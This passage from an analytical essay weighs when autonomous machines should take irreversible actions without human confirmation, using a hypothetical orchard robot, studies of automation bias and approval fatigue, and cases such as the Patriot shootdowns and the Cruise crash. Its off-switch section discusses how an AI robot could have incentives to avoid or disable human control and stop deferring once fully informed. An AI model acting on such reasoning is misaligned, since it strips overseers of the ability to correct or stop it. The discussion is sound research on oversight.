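| Mistakes wrongly approved (m) | Threshold for acting alone | Loss from asking at 97% confidence | Loss from asking at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 99.6% | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Nine in ten | 98.0% | 14.5 | 5.5 |

Felling without asking loses 15 at 97% confidence and 5 at 99%. A lower threshold means that asking has become less useful, not that felling has become safer. If the farmer approves nine in ten mistakes, asking is no longer worthwhile at 99% confidence.

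The farmer can also refuse a felling that was right. If this happens for a share r of the diseased trees and each refusal loses W, the robot should fell without asking if

(1 − p)(1 − m)L < c + prW

Suppose the farmer never approves a mistaken felling but refuses 2% of correct ones, and each diseased tree left standing eventually kills a healthy neighbour, so W is 500. The threshold then falls from 99.8% to about 97.8%. A few wrong refusals affect the threshold more than approving half of the mistakes would, because nearly all the trees the robot asks about at this level of confidence are diseased.

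The value of m depends on which mistakes reach the farmer. A farmer who correctly diagnoses 95% of all trees from photographs may still approve nearly every mistake the robot makes at high confidence, if those trees have herbicide scorch that both of them confuse with the disease. A farmer who remembers spraying that row last week would catch those mistakes. Confirmation improves accuracy only if the person has information the robot lacks or makes different errors from the same information.

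Measuring m takes some effort because a good robot makes few mistakes. At 99.8% confidence, only one question in 500 concerns a healthy tree. Testers could add photographs of healthy trees, falsely labelled as diseased, to the farmer's questions and count how many the farmer approves. The saw would have to be disconnected during the test so that an approval could not cut a healthy tree.

### Experiments on automation bias

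Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. To study this in a military setting, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds in which the aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

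People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. When the advice came from an AI system, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn had expected this pattern because they theorized that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. People who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. However, changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these rates measure reliance on the advice rather than mistakes.

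*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up, comes closer to measuring m. The researchers ran the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier respondents who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture was enough to find the right answer, the predicted chance of switching to wrong AI advice was 18.2% for the civilians and 8.3% for the cadets. The cadets also paid more attention to whether their adviser had undergone extensive testing. Their training may explain the difference, but they also differed from the civilians in other ways and took the survey three years later, so the study cannot establish this.

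In an orchard, m could be much higher than these rates, which include only people who changed their answer. Someone who had already made the same mistake as the machine would also approve the felling. The civilians averaged 52% in the practice rounds, hardly better than guessing between two options. The participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a farmer who receives the message "97% diseased, fell?" sees the robot's answer first. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs encouraged people to verify the machine's output independently. The orchard robot could do this by showing the photograph and asking for a diagnosis before it reveals its own.

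Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make wrong refusals a bigger problem than wrong approvals. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. It is based on about as many rounds as one would expect for all the easier rounds with AI advice.

A more accurate robot may also make its supervisor less careful. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A farmer who has seen 400 correct diagnoses in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely.

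### Approval fatigue

Some of the most direct evidence on people who approve one action after another comes from coding agents, programs in which a language model writes software and asks permission to run commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't show that users are careless.

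A test using commands known to be dangerous is more informative. According to the blog Hyrax, Anthropic's testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, which makes m about 0.86. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not decline. Anthropic used the comparison to support making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in the result. Testers may also be less careful than people whose own files are at risk.

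If the farmer's attention declined in the same way, the value of a question would depend on how many the robot had already asked. At 98% confidence, a question prevents a loss of 0.02 × 0.17 × 500 = 1.7 early in the day, but only 0.5 after 50 questions. Asking adds a loss of 1, so it is worthwhile early in the day but not after 50 questions. A rule that requires confirmation for every tree would use up the farmer's attention on easy cases. The robot should save its questions for the trees where its confidence is lowest or where a mistake would be worst.

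Approval also fails when the person cannot tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. These reports cannot show how often review works, because people rarely report accidents they prevented.

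*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a 12-person study in which users could describe paying less attention but often did not notice it at the time. Asking the farmer "are you still checking these?" would therefore be a poor test of their attention.

Some developers rely less on approving individual actions. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In effect, they had moved from confirming each action to supervising the agent as it worked. This works for software if they can restore an earlier version, but in the orchard, reviewing the results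 comes too late to prevent a mistake that cannot be undone.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a U.S. Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

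The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. Its criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado matched them as it began its descent. The crew saw a symbol for an incoming missile and had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The battery's crew could check whether the object answered an electronic friend-or-foe signal, and it did not. The object was a Tornado whose answering equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew did not know about. Aircraft could also answer in a simpler, unencrypted mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for it at the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider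 picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought this picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

The computer had also used the missing reply as one of its criteria, so the crew's check for a reply repeated part of the computer's test and could not reveal the error. A person decided to launch, but for this kind of mistake m was probably close to one. The crew's training raised m further because it taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the object had been a missile.

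A Patriot battery also shot down an American F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted three deaths in the two shootdowns and listed another incident in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to a war with 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles.

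These numbers make false alarms hard to avoid. A system that never missed a missile and misclassified only one friendly flight in 10,000 would still raise about four false alarms alongside nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. Philip Coyle, a former director of testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. A person could have used that knowledge to overrule a label of "enemy aircraft". The knowledge was less useful to a crew whose screen showed a missile, because they would first have had to doubt that the object was a missile.

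The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. But it also judged Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success and accepted that heavy missile attacks would require automatic operation. More human control can also lead to mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

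### When nobody can answer in time

The robot sometimes has to choose without an answer, because the deadline is too short or the link to the person has failed. Suppose the orchard robot's radio fails at dusk and, as in the earlier example of the sleeping farmer, a diseased tree left until morning has a 10% chance of killing one healthy neighbour. The robot can fell the tree, wait, or cover it with an insect net, which costs 2 and lowers the chance of spread to 2%. If the farmer answers correctly in the morning, the average losses are:

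| Fallback | At 90% confidence | At 97% | At 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell now | 50 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Wait for the farmer | 46 | 49.5 | 50.8 |
| Cover the tree, then wait | 12 | 12.7 | 13.0 |

Covering the tree is the best choice up to about 97.5% confidence, even though it neither cures the tree nor settles the diagnosis. A designer can often make a lost link less dangerous by giving the robot a reversible action to take while it waits.

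If the robot has no reversible action available, whether it should act or keep waiting depends on how much longer it expects to wait. The time it has already waited does not matter, because acting now cannot undo any spread that has already happened. A robot that has been offline for five hours should keep waiting if the radio will probably work again in ten minutes.

Prior authorisation is another fallback. The farmer could allow the robot to fell trees in the north field when the radio fails and the robot's confidence is above 99%, but exclude the trees whose loss would be worst, such as the last specimen of an old variety.

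The Patriot battery had such a fallback. Its rules allowed it to fire in self-defence without contacting headquarters, so the crew could act on their own when they had unusually little information. A lost link normally calls for more caution, because it cuts off information as well as approval. An orchard robot can stop at little risk to itself, but waiting is dangerous for people who believe a missile is approaching. Where every fallback is dangerous, the best remedies have to be in place before the alarm. For Patriot, they included narrower criteria, the missing codes and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

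### Choosing what kind of help to request

When someone is available, the robot can ask for more than a yes or no. Hagenow and Shah (2025), in *REALM*, developed a method for choosing between three kinds of help. The person can pick one of several options, correct part of a movement, or take over by remote control. The robot generates 50 possible continuations of its current movement and estimates how much uncertainty, measured as entropy, would remain after each kind of help. It then computes the value

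V = λ(h_max − h)/(h_max − h_min)

where h is the average remaining entropy, h_max and h_min are its upper and lower limits, and λ is a weight that is lower for help that demands more effort. The researchers set the weights by trial and error to 1 for no help, 0.954 for a choice, 0.885 for a correction and 0.862 for remote control.

Suppose the continuations split into two clear paths. If having the person choose one would bring the fraction in the formula to 0.95, offering the choice has a value of 0.906. Remote control removes nearly all the uncertainty but has a value of only 0.862, so the robot offers the choice. If the continuations scatter in all directions, a choice might bring the fraction to only 0.55. Offering it would then have a value of 0.525, so the robot asks the person to take over.

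Hagenow and Shah tested their system, REALM, with ten people and a robot arm that had to pick up a part, fit it into a holder and drop it into the right bin. The robot had no camera, so the people had the information it lacked. All ten completed the task with REALM, using significantly less time and input than with a simpler system that requested remote control whenever the robot's planned movements varied too much. Seven preferred REALM. While using the simpler system, one person dropped the part, could not recover it and had to repeat the trial, so taking control from the robot carries its own risk of irreversible mistakes.

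The method assumes that people give nearly optimal input and that variation in the robot's plans signals that it needs help. It therefore misses cases in which the robot is confidently wrong. It also does not account for the consequences of a mistake, so doubt about which of two harmless paths to take counts as much as doubt about which of two trees to cut.

A designer could add the consequences by giving each kind of help its own loss and m. Suppose the farmer loses 1 by checking a photograph, which misses half of the mistakes, and 5 by walking to the tree, which misses one in twenty. At 97% confidence, the average loss is 8.5 with the photograph and 5.75 with the walk, so the robot should ask the farmer to come. At 99%, the losses are 3.5 and 5.25, so the photograph is enough. At 99.7%, the average loss from felling without asking is 1.5, which is less than with either check.

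### The off-switch game

In these examples, a designer decides when the robot has to ask. A robot that chooses actions by their expected value might have an incentive to avoid human control, since it cannot finish a task after someone has switched it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such a robot would defer to a human without being required to.

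In their game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. Let U be the action's value to the person, with switching off worth zero. A perfectly rational person allows the action only if U is not negative, so the robot's gain from deferring is

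Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Suppose that felling the right tree is worth 500 to the farmer, felling the wrong one is worth −500, and the robot is 97% confident. Acting at once is worth 470 on average and deferring is worth 485. The gain of 15 is the loss that a perfect farmer would prevent.

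This makes deferring worthwhile at any confidence below 100%, but only because the question is free and the person makes no mistakes. To illustrate the second condition, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. In the orchard, if the farmer is wrong with probability e, whether or not the tree is diseased, deferring is worth 485 − 500e. That exceeds the 470 from acting without asking only if e is below 3%. When wrongly acting and wrongly holding back are equally bad, a robot that is 97% confident should defer only to someone who is right more than 97% of the time.

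For a bell-shaped belief with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, π′ is its slope, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the person's choices depend strongly on what the action is worth. The second is what overruling would cost if the person did it at random. A designer can strengthen the incentive to defer by making the robot less certain, but a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants becomes less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

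*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that bell-shaped beliefs and this model of human error are usually unrealistic, and it works out the robot's choice for arbitrary beliefs and error models. A deeper problem is that the person's decision is the game's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites a related objection, the problem of fully updated deference. Once the robot has learned everything it can about what people want, it learns nothing new from their instructions and no longer has this reason to obey them.

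The argument is also weakest for overconfident robots, which most need correction. If the robot is certain of U, it will defer only to a person who never makes a mistake. A robot that is wrongly certain that the farmer wants every diseased tree felled would treat a refusal as the farmer's error. A rule that requires confirmation regardless of the robot's calculation does not have this weakness.

### Confirmation as a source of responsibility

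Some people would require confirmation even if it prevented no mistakes. On this view, a person who can explain the decision and answer for it afterwards should decide whether to destroy something irreplaceable or kill someone. Suppose the robot fells a neighbour's healthy tree. If the farmer approved the felling, the neighbour can ask why, demand an apology and expect the farmer to act differently next time. The neighbour gets none of this from a robot that decides alone, even if its error rate is one in 1,000 and lower than the farmer's.

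The usual reply is that a nominal approver only takes the blame. If the farmer has to approve 400 photographs in an evening, with a few seconds for each, the approval puts the farmer's name on the record but involves hardly any judgement. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. This can even make it less clear who is responsible, because the manufacturer and the people who set the rules can point to the approval.

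The Patriot case supports part of this reply. The crew made the final decision, but *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that they had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry traced the accident to factors including the classification criteria, the rules, the training, the missing equipment and the planning of flight routes. The crew did not become scapegoats, at least officially. But their decision to fire did not make them clearly responsible for the error either, because other people had determined what they saw, how long they had and how far they should trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that when procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors are attributable to the senior commanders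 behind those procedures.

The argument from responsibility is therefore strongest when the person has a real choice, which requires enough time, some information that doesn't come from the machine, and the freedom to refuse without a penalty. The person doesn't have to be more accurate than the robot. A farmer who examines a tree in person and wrongly approves the felling is responsible for that mistake. If the farmer instead approves all the photographs without looking at them, the responsibility is mainly for having agreed to work that way. A farmer who sets the robot's threshold and chooses where it works may have more control over what happens to the trees than one who taps "approve" 400 times.

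## Machines that already take irreversible actions without confirmation

The orchard robot is imaginary, but engineers have built machines that kill animals, shock hearts and destroy rockets without a person approving each action. Some act on a live confidence estimate, as the orchard robot does, while others apply fixed rules that people tested before the machine went into use. The machines also differ in how well they were tested and whether they could have asked a person first.

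### Starfish robots

The closest real counterpart to the orchard robot is COTSbot, a small submarine built by roboticists at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT). It uses cameras to find crown-of-thorns starfish and injects them with a lethal dose of bile salts. The starfish eat coral, and QUT (2015) blames them for an estimated 40% of the Great Barrier Reef's decline in coral cover. COTSbot's creator, Matthew Dunbabin, had a detection system more than a decade earlier but shelved it because there was no efficient way to kill the animals, according to Digital Trends. Killing one starfish took up to ten injections until researchers at James Cook University developed a method that needs only one, The New Daily (2015) reports.

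COTSbot estimates whether an object is a crown-of-thorns starfish. Its classifier learned from thousands of still images of the reef and from divers' videos, according to Vision Systems Design's *Vision-guided underwater robot to seek and destroy harmful starfish* (2015). If the robot is unsure, it takes a photograph, which it can send to a person to check, and it can use the confirmed picture to improve later detection. The robot therefore acts only when it is confident enough, and it loses little by waiting because a starfish moves slowly and the robot or a diver can return for it.

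The developers reduced human involvement in stages. Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish* reports that in early trials, a cable linked the robot to a boat with Wi-Fi, and the researchers checked every starfish it identified and approved each injection. Once the robot had worked well this way, they only monitored it. QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species* describes a robot that runs without a cable and with minimal human interaction. In effect, it has prior authorisation to kill one species on one reef. Radio signals hardly travel through seawater, so asking a person to confirm an injection during a dive is harder without the cable. The robot can also kill up to 200 starfish in eight hours, and at that rate someone would have to confirm an injection every two or three minutes.

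The published figures give the detector's accuracy, not the confidence required for an injection. IEEE Spectrum's *Poison-Injecting Robot Submarine Assassinates Sea Stars to Save Coral Reefs* (2015) puts COTSbot's detection performance at "well over 99%", and ICT Career's *Robot trained to help Reef* quotes Dunbabin giving 99.4% for its successor, RangerBot. Even at that accuracy, many injections could be wrong if starfish are rare. If RangerBot examined 10,000 objects, 100 of them starfish, and correctly identified 99.4% of both the starfish and the other objects, it would inject about 99 starfish and 59 other things, so more than a third of its injections would be wrong.

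A higher threshold reduces these mistakes but misses more starfish. Feras Dayoub, who designed the detection software, says in Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous underwater vehicle designed to destroy harmful starfish successfully deployed* (2016) that the goal is to avoid any false positives. Missing a starfish does little harm because divers follow the robots and deal with the rest.

It is less clear how much harm a wrong injection does. Dunbabin said the injection is fatal to the starfish but "doesn't affect anything else on the reef". If that includes an animal the robot injects by mistake, the error wastes little more than a dose of bile salts, and a moderate threshold would be enough. He also said RangerBot could inject "once the identification is confirmed", which leaves open whether the robot or a person confirms it. Cosmos described the autonomous trials as a success, but a count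 of wrongly injected animals would be better evidence.

### Automatic defibrillators

An automatic external defibrillator reads the heart's electrical activity through two pads on the chest and decides whether a shock could help. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the main rhythms that need a shock are coarse ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers without pumping, and rapid ventricular tachycardia, in which it beats too fast to pump well. Philips's algorithm checks the contact between the pads and the skin, looks for interference, and then classifies the rhythm (Philips, 2017).

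Many defibrillators still have a button for the rescuer to press, mainly to give the rescuer time to check that nobody is touching the patient. A bystander who cannot read a heart trace cannot confirm that the machine's diagnosis is right. Fully automatic versions don't need a rescuer at the moment of the shock. Engineers developed them for unattended patients, according to Google Patents' *AED faster time to shock method and device*.

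The rule for shocking is fixed before anyone buys the device. In the manual for a ZOLL defibrillator reproduced in ManualsLib's *ECG Analysis Algorithm Accuracy*, the device measures features such as the rate and regularity of the heartbeat and advises a shock only if several three-second segments are shockable. The manual lists these goals and test samples:

| Rhythm | Right decision | Required share of right decisions | Recordings tested |
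|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | Shock | Above 90% | 536 |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | Above 75% | 80 |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Above 99% | 2,210 |
| Other rhythms with a heartbeat | No shock | Above 95% | 819 |
| No electrical activity | No shock | Above 95% | 115 |

Sensitivity is the share of correct decisions for rhythms that need a shock, and specificity is the share for rhythms that do not. The goals come from an American Heart Association task force, whose recommendations Kerber and colleagues published in 1997. An international standard is less detailed. According to another device's test report on ManualsLib, it requires a specificity above 95% but does not include the task force's stricter goal for normal rhythms.

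The task force's goals roughly follow the harm each mistake would do. A needless shock can stop a heart that is beating normally, so the specificity goal is highest for normal rhythms. If the heart has no electrical activity, a needless shock mostly wastes time that the rescuer could spend on chest compressions. The goals tolerate more missed shocks than needless ones, even though untreated fibrillation is fatal. One likely reason is that the device can detect fibrillation it missed when it analyses the rhythm again after a few minutes of compressions, but it can't undo a shock.

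Some rhythms fall between these groups, and doctors are unsure whether a shock helps. For these rhythms, the manual gives no goal and reports only the results, from 69 recordings of one such rhythm and 28 of another. The task force therefore left the most doubtful cases to the manufacturers.

The tests are large enough for goals of 90% or 99% but not for much stricter ones. The manual for one Philips defibrillator lists 300 recordings of normal rhythms, a specificity above 99% and a lower confidence limit of 97%, so the true rate of needless shocks could be as high as 3%. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 300 recordings would show only that the rate is below 1%. The recordings came from the manufacturer's own databases, and the task force also relied on manufacturers to present data on their own devices. Real emergencies add movement, poorly placed pads and chest compressions,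 so a test on stored recordings is reliable only to the extent that it includes these problems.

### Rockets that end their own flight

A rocket that leaves its planned path can fall on people, so most large rockets carry a system that can end the flight. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground watched tracking data and sent the command by radio. An automated flight termination unit makes this decision on board. Engineers load limits before launch, such as the boundaries of the safe corridor, and the unit destroys the rocket or shuts down its engines if tracking data show the rocket has crossed one.

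The unit calculates where the rocket is and where it is heading. Safety analysts weighed the value of the rocket against the danger to people below when they drew the limits, so the unit doesn't. Asking somebody would often take too long. A rocket moving at 2 kilometres a second covers 10 kilometres in the five seconds an officer takes to look, decide and send the command.

American launch rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) require the system to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, meaning that it may fail in at most one flight in 1,000. Engineers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show this by testing whole systems. The rules instead allow them to predict reliability with a statistical model, if it accounts for every component and for the effects of storage, transport and flight conditions.

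Duplicate equipment makes the reliability figure easier to reach. If two units each work 97% of the time and fail independently, at least one works in 99.91% of flights, and about 100 trials without a failure are enough to show a 97% success rate. But a second unit can also destroy a rocket that is on course. If each unit does this by mistake in one flight in 10,000 and either can act alone, the risk doubles to about one in 5,000. If destroying the rocket required both units, this mistake would be much rarer, but the system would work in only 94% of flights. For command systems that send the order from the ground, the Code of Federal Regulations requires that no single failure stop the system from working or cause it to send an unwanted order.

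The 0.999 requirement covers whether the equipment works when needed. A reliable unit with a badly drawn limit would still destroy a harmless rocket or fail to destroy a dangerous one. Software is particularly difficult because two units running the same program can make the same error at the same time. A Federal Aviation Administration notice in the Federal Register (2025) introduces guidance for one class of termination systems but excludes component software, such as the software in automated units. Engineers typically handle that software under an appendix to a separate standard, RCC 319-19. These requirements concern design, so they do not measure how often automated units have decided correctly in flight.

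### OSIRIS-REx at the asteroid Bennu

On 20 October 2020, NASA's spacecraft OSIRIS-REx briefly touched the asteroid Bennu to collect rock and dust. Bennu was more than 300 million kilometres away, and a radio signal took about 18 minutes to reach Earth. By the time a picture of the last metres of the descent arrived, the spacecraft had already touched the surface or backed away, so people could not have used the picture to confirm the landing beforehand.

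However, they had prepared the decision in detail. Bennu was much rockier than expected. The team had planned for a landing site 50 metres across, but the largest safe area was 16 metres wide, according to Draper's *OSIRIS-REx Collects a Sample from Asteroid Bennu*. The team therefore replaced the planned laser navigation with a more precise backup system, Natural Feature Tracking, which compared live images of the surface with a stored catalogue to work out where the spacecraft was and where it would touch down.

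The spacecraft also carried a hazard map with boulder heights and crater depths. The OSIRIS-REx mission's *Natural Feature Tracking* explains that the spacecraft would back away on its own if the predicted touchdown point was in a red or yellow part of the map, and continue if it was in a green part. The live estimate was therefore of a position, and people had decided beforehand which positions were safe. *Contact with Bennu! Flight Performance Versus Prediction of OSIRIS-REx TAG Sample Collection* (2022) describes how, before the attempt, the team combined the map with an analysis of navigation errors to predict the probability of safe contact.

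The spacecraft could defer by backing away. That would have given up the attempt but kept the spacecraft safe, while landing on a boulder could have ended the mission, so the unsafe areas could be drawn generously. A defibrillator has no similarly safe option, because withholding a shock from a patient with fibrillation is also dangerous.

The spacecraft touched down within 1 metre of its target and collected a sample on the first attempt. The nearest edge of the safe area was about 8 metres from the centre, so the landing is strong evidence for the navigation. It is weaker evidence for the abort rule, which never had to stop the descent. The map also protected only against hazards it recorded, such as boulders and craters.

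### Surgery on removed pig organs

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a robot perform part of a gallbladder removal on organs taken from pigs. The robot had to clip tubes shut and then cut them. A misplaced grip is easy to correct, but cutting the wrong tube in a living patient can cause a lasting injury.

SRT-H has two parts, both trained on demonstrations. A planner processes the scene and generates an instruction in words, either for the next step or to correct an error, and a second model turns the instruction into movements. In the test, the robot completed the procedure without human intervention on all eight gallbladders, none of which had been used in training.

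The planner's corrections can prevent an error from leading to a wrong cut, but they don't make cutting conditional on the robot's confidence. The paper's abstract mentions no threshold above which the robot may cut and no point at which it should ask a surgeon. The success rate is therefore better evidence of the robot's skill than of its ability to detect its own uncertainty. A robot that succeeds on only 69% of gallbladders would still have about a 5% chance of eight successes in a row. People in the laboratory could have stepped in, and a mistake would only have spoiled an organ from a dead animal. An operation on a patient would need a separate justification, because a mistake would do far more harm.

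### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:29 in the evening, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its dealings with regulators, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a state regulator. Exponent gives the following times relative to the moment when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian:

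| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel has run over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts because her body resists the movement |
| 5.8 | The car detects a mismatch between its wheels and starts an immediate stop |
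| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

Exponent concluded that even a human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. The car's more serious mistake was to move again. Its software estimated how severe a collision was, based partly on which side of the car was hit, and chose a response by a fixed rule. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car would make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a side collision, it would move to the outermost lane to avoid blocking traffic.

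The car classified the frontal collision as a side collision because its laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg just before the impact, and its software was using an inaccurate estimate of her position. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software kept searching for a place to stop. It briefly detected her legs while she was under the car but did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped because of an apparent wheel fault, and the software still had not recognised that a person was underneath.

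The car had to brake within a fraction of a second, but it had no comparable deadline for pulling over. Suppose staying in the lane does 1 unit of harm, through blocked traffic and a small risk of another collision, and moving with a person underneath does 10,000. The car should then move only if the chance that somebody is there is below one in 10,000. A car that has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her position has no basis for an estimate that low.

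Cruise had remote assistants who could have looked at the scene, but the car paused for less than a tenth of a second. According to a Cruise employee's notes, one assistant saw the pedestrian thrown onto the hood, and another saw the car already pulling over. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the team saw. Exponent found that an alert human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

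The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, finding that pulling over had "increased the risk of, and may have caused" further injury. Cruise then recalled the software, which ran on 950 vehicles according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. According to NHTSA's summary of the investigation, Cruise said the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. All 950 vehicles had the same rule, so they would probably have repeated the mistake in the same situation.

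Quinn Emanuel's report repeats Cruise's claim that this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. That record is some evidence of how well the cars avoided pedestrians but almost none of what they did after hitting one, because the rule for that situation had hardly ever operated on the road. An orchard robot that had felled thousands of trees, but never one with a person nearby, could have a similar gap in its record.

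The crash also showed that regulators depend on companies to report failures. The California DMV accused Cruise of failing to disclose the pull-over at a meeting the next day. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Cruise relied on a video to show what had happened, but poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing all of it clearly, and no Cruise employee pointed out the dragging to them. The law firm found no evidence of an intention to deceive, but regulators need a complete account to decide how much freedom a machine should have, regardless of the company's intent.

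### Why people allowed these machines to act

Three common explanations for letting a machine take an irreversible action without confirmation are that the task is narrow, that there is too little time to ask, and that doing nothing would be worse. All three apply to defibrillators and to flight termination systems. A patient in ventricular fibrillation dies without treatment, and an officer has only seconds to respond when a rocket is heading for a town.

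The other cases fit less well. OSIRIS-REx had a narrow task and no time to ask for confirmation, but backing away would not have been a disaster. A starfish robot can wait or take a photograph, and leaving one starfish alive for another day hardly harms the reef. SRT-H had no deadline, and stopping would have harmed nobody.

Action was acceptable in those last two cases because a mistake would do little harm. Under the cost-based threshold, less harmful mistakes lower the confidence that a machine needs, just as dangerous delays do. If wrongly injecting an animal is as bad as asking for confirmation 20 times, a starfish robot needs only 95% confidence to inject without asking.

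A machine's error rate is easier to test when the machine faces a narrow range of situations, though this does not change the harm from acting wrongly or from waiting. A defibrillator faces a short list of heart rhythms that doctors have studied for decades, and testers can collect hundreds of recordings of the common ones. After a collision, the Cruise software had to choose only between staying and pulling over, but the situations in which it had to choose were varied and rare. A narrow range of situations is therefore better grounds for letting a machine act than a short list of possible actions.

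Of the six cases, only the starfish robots clearly change what they do when they are unsure of an identification. The defibrillators, rockets, spacecraft and cars apply preset rules to live measurements, so people make the main judgement about acceptable risk before the machine starts work. This suggests that live confidence estimates are less common than the orchard example might imply, but six cases cannot establish a general rule, especially since companies tend to publicise their successes.

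| Basis for acting | Machine | What it estimates and when it acts | Who set the rule, and the evidence | Could it have asked a person? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live confidence estimate | COTSbot and RangerBot | Whether an object is the starfish; injects if sure, photographs if unsure | University developers; training images, then trials with human approval | Yes, most easily by cable | Developers reported over 99% accuracy |
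| Fixed rule tested in advance | Defibrillator | Heart rhythm; shocks if several segments qualify | Medical task force and manufacturers; hundreds of recordings | Rarely in time, unless a doctor was present | Required specificity of 95% to 99%, depending on the rhythm |
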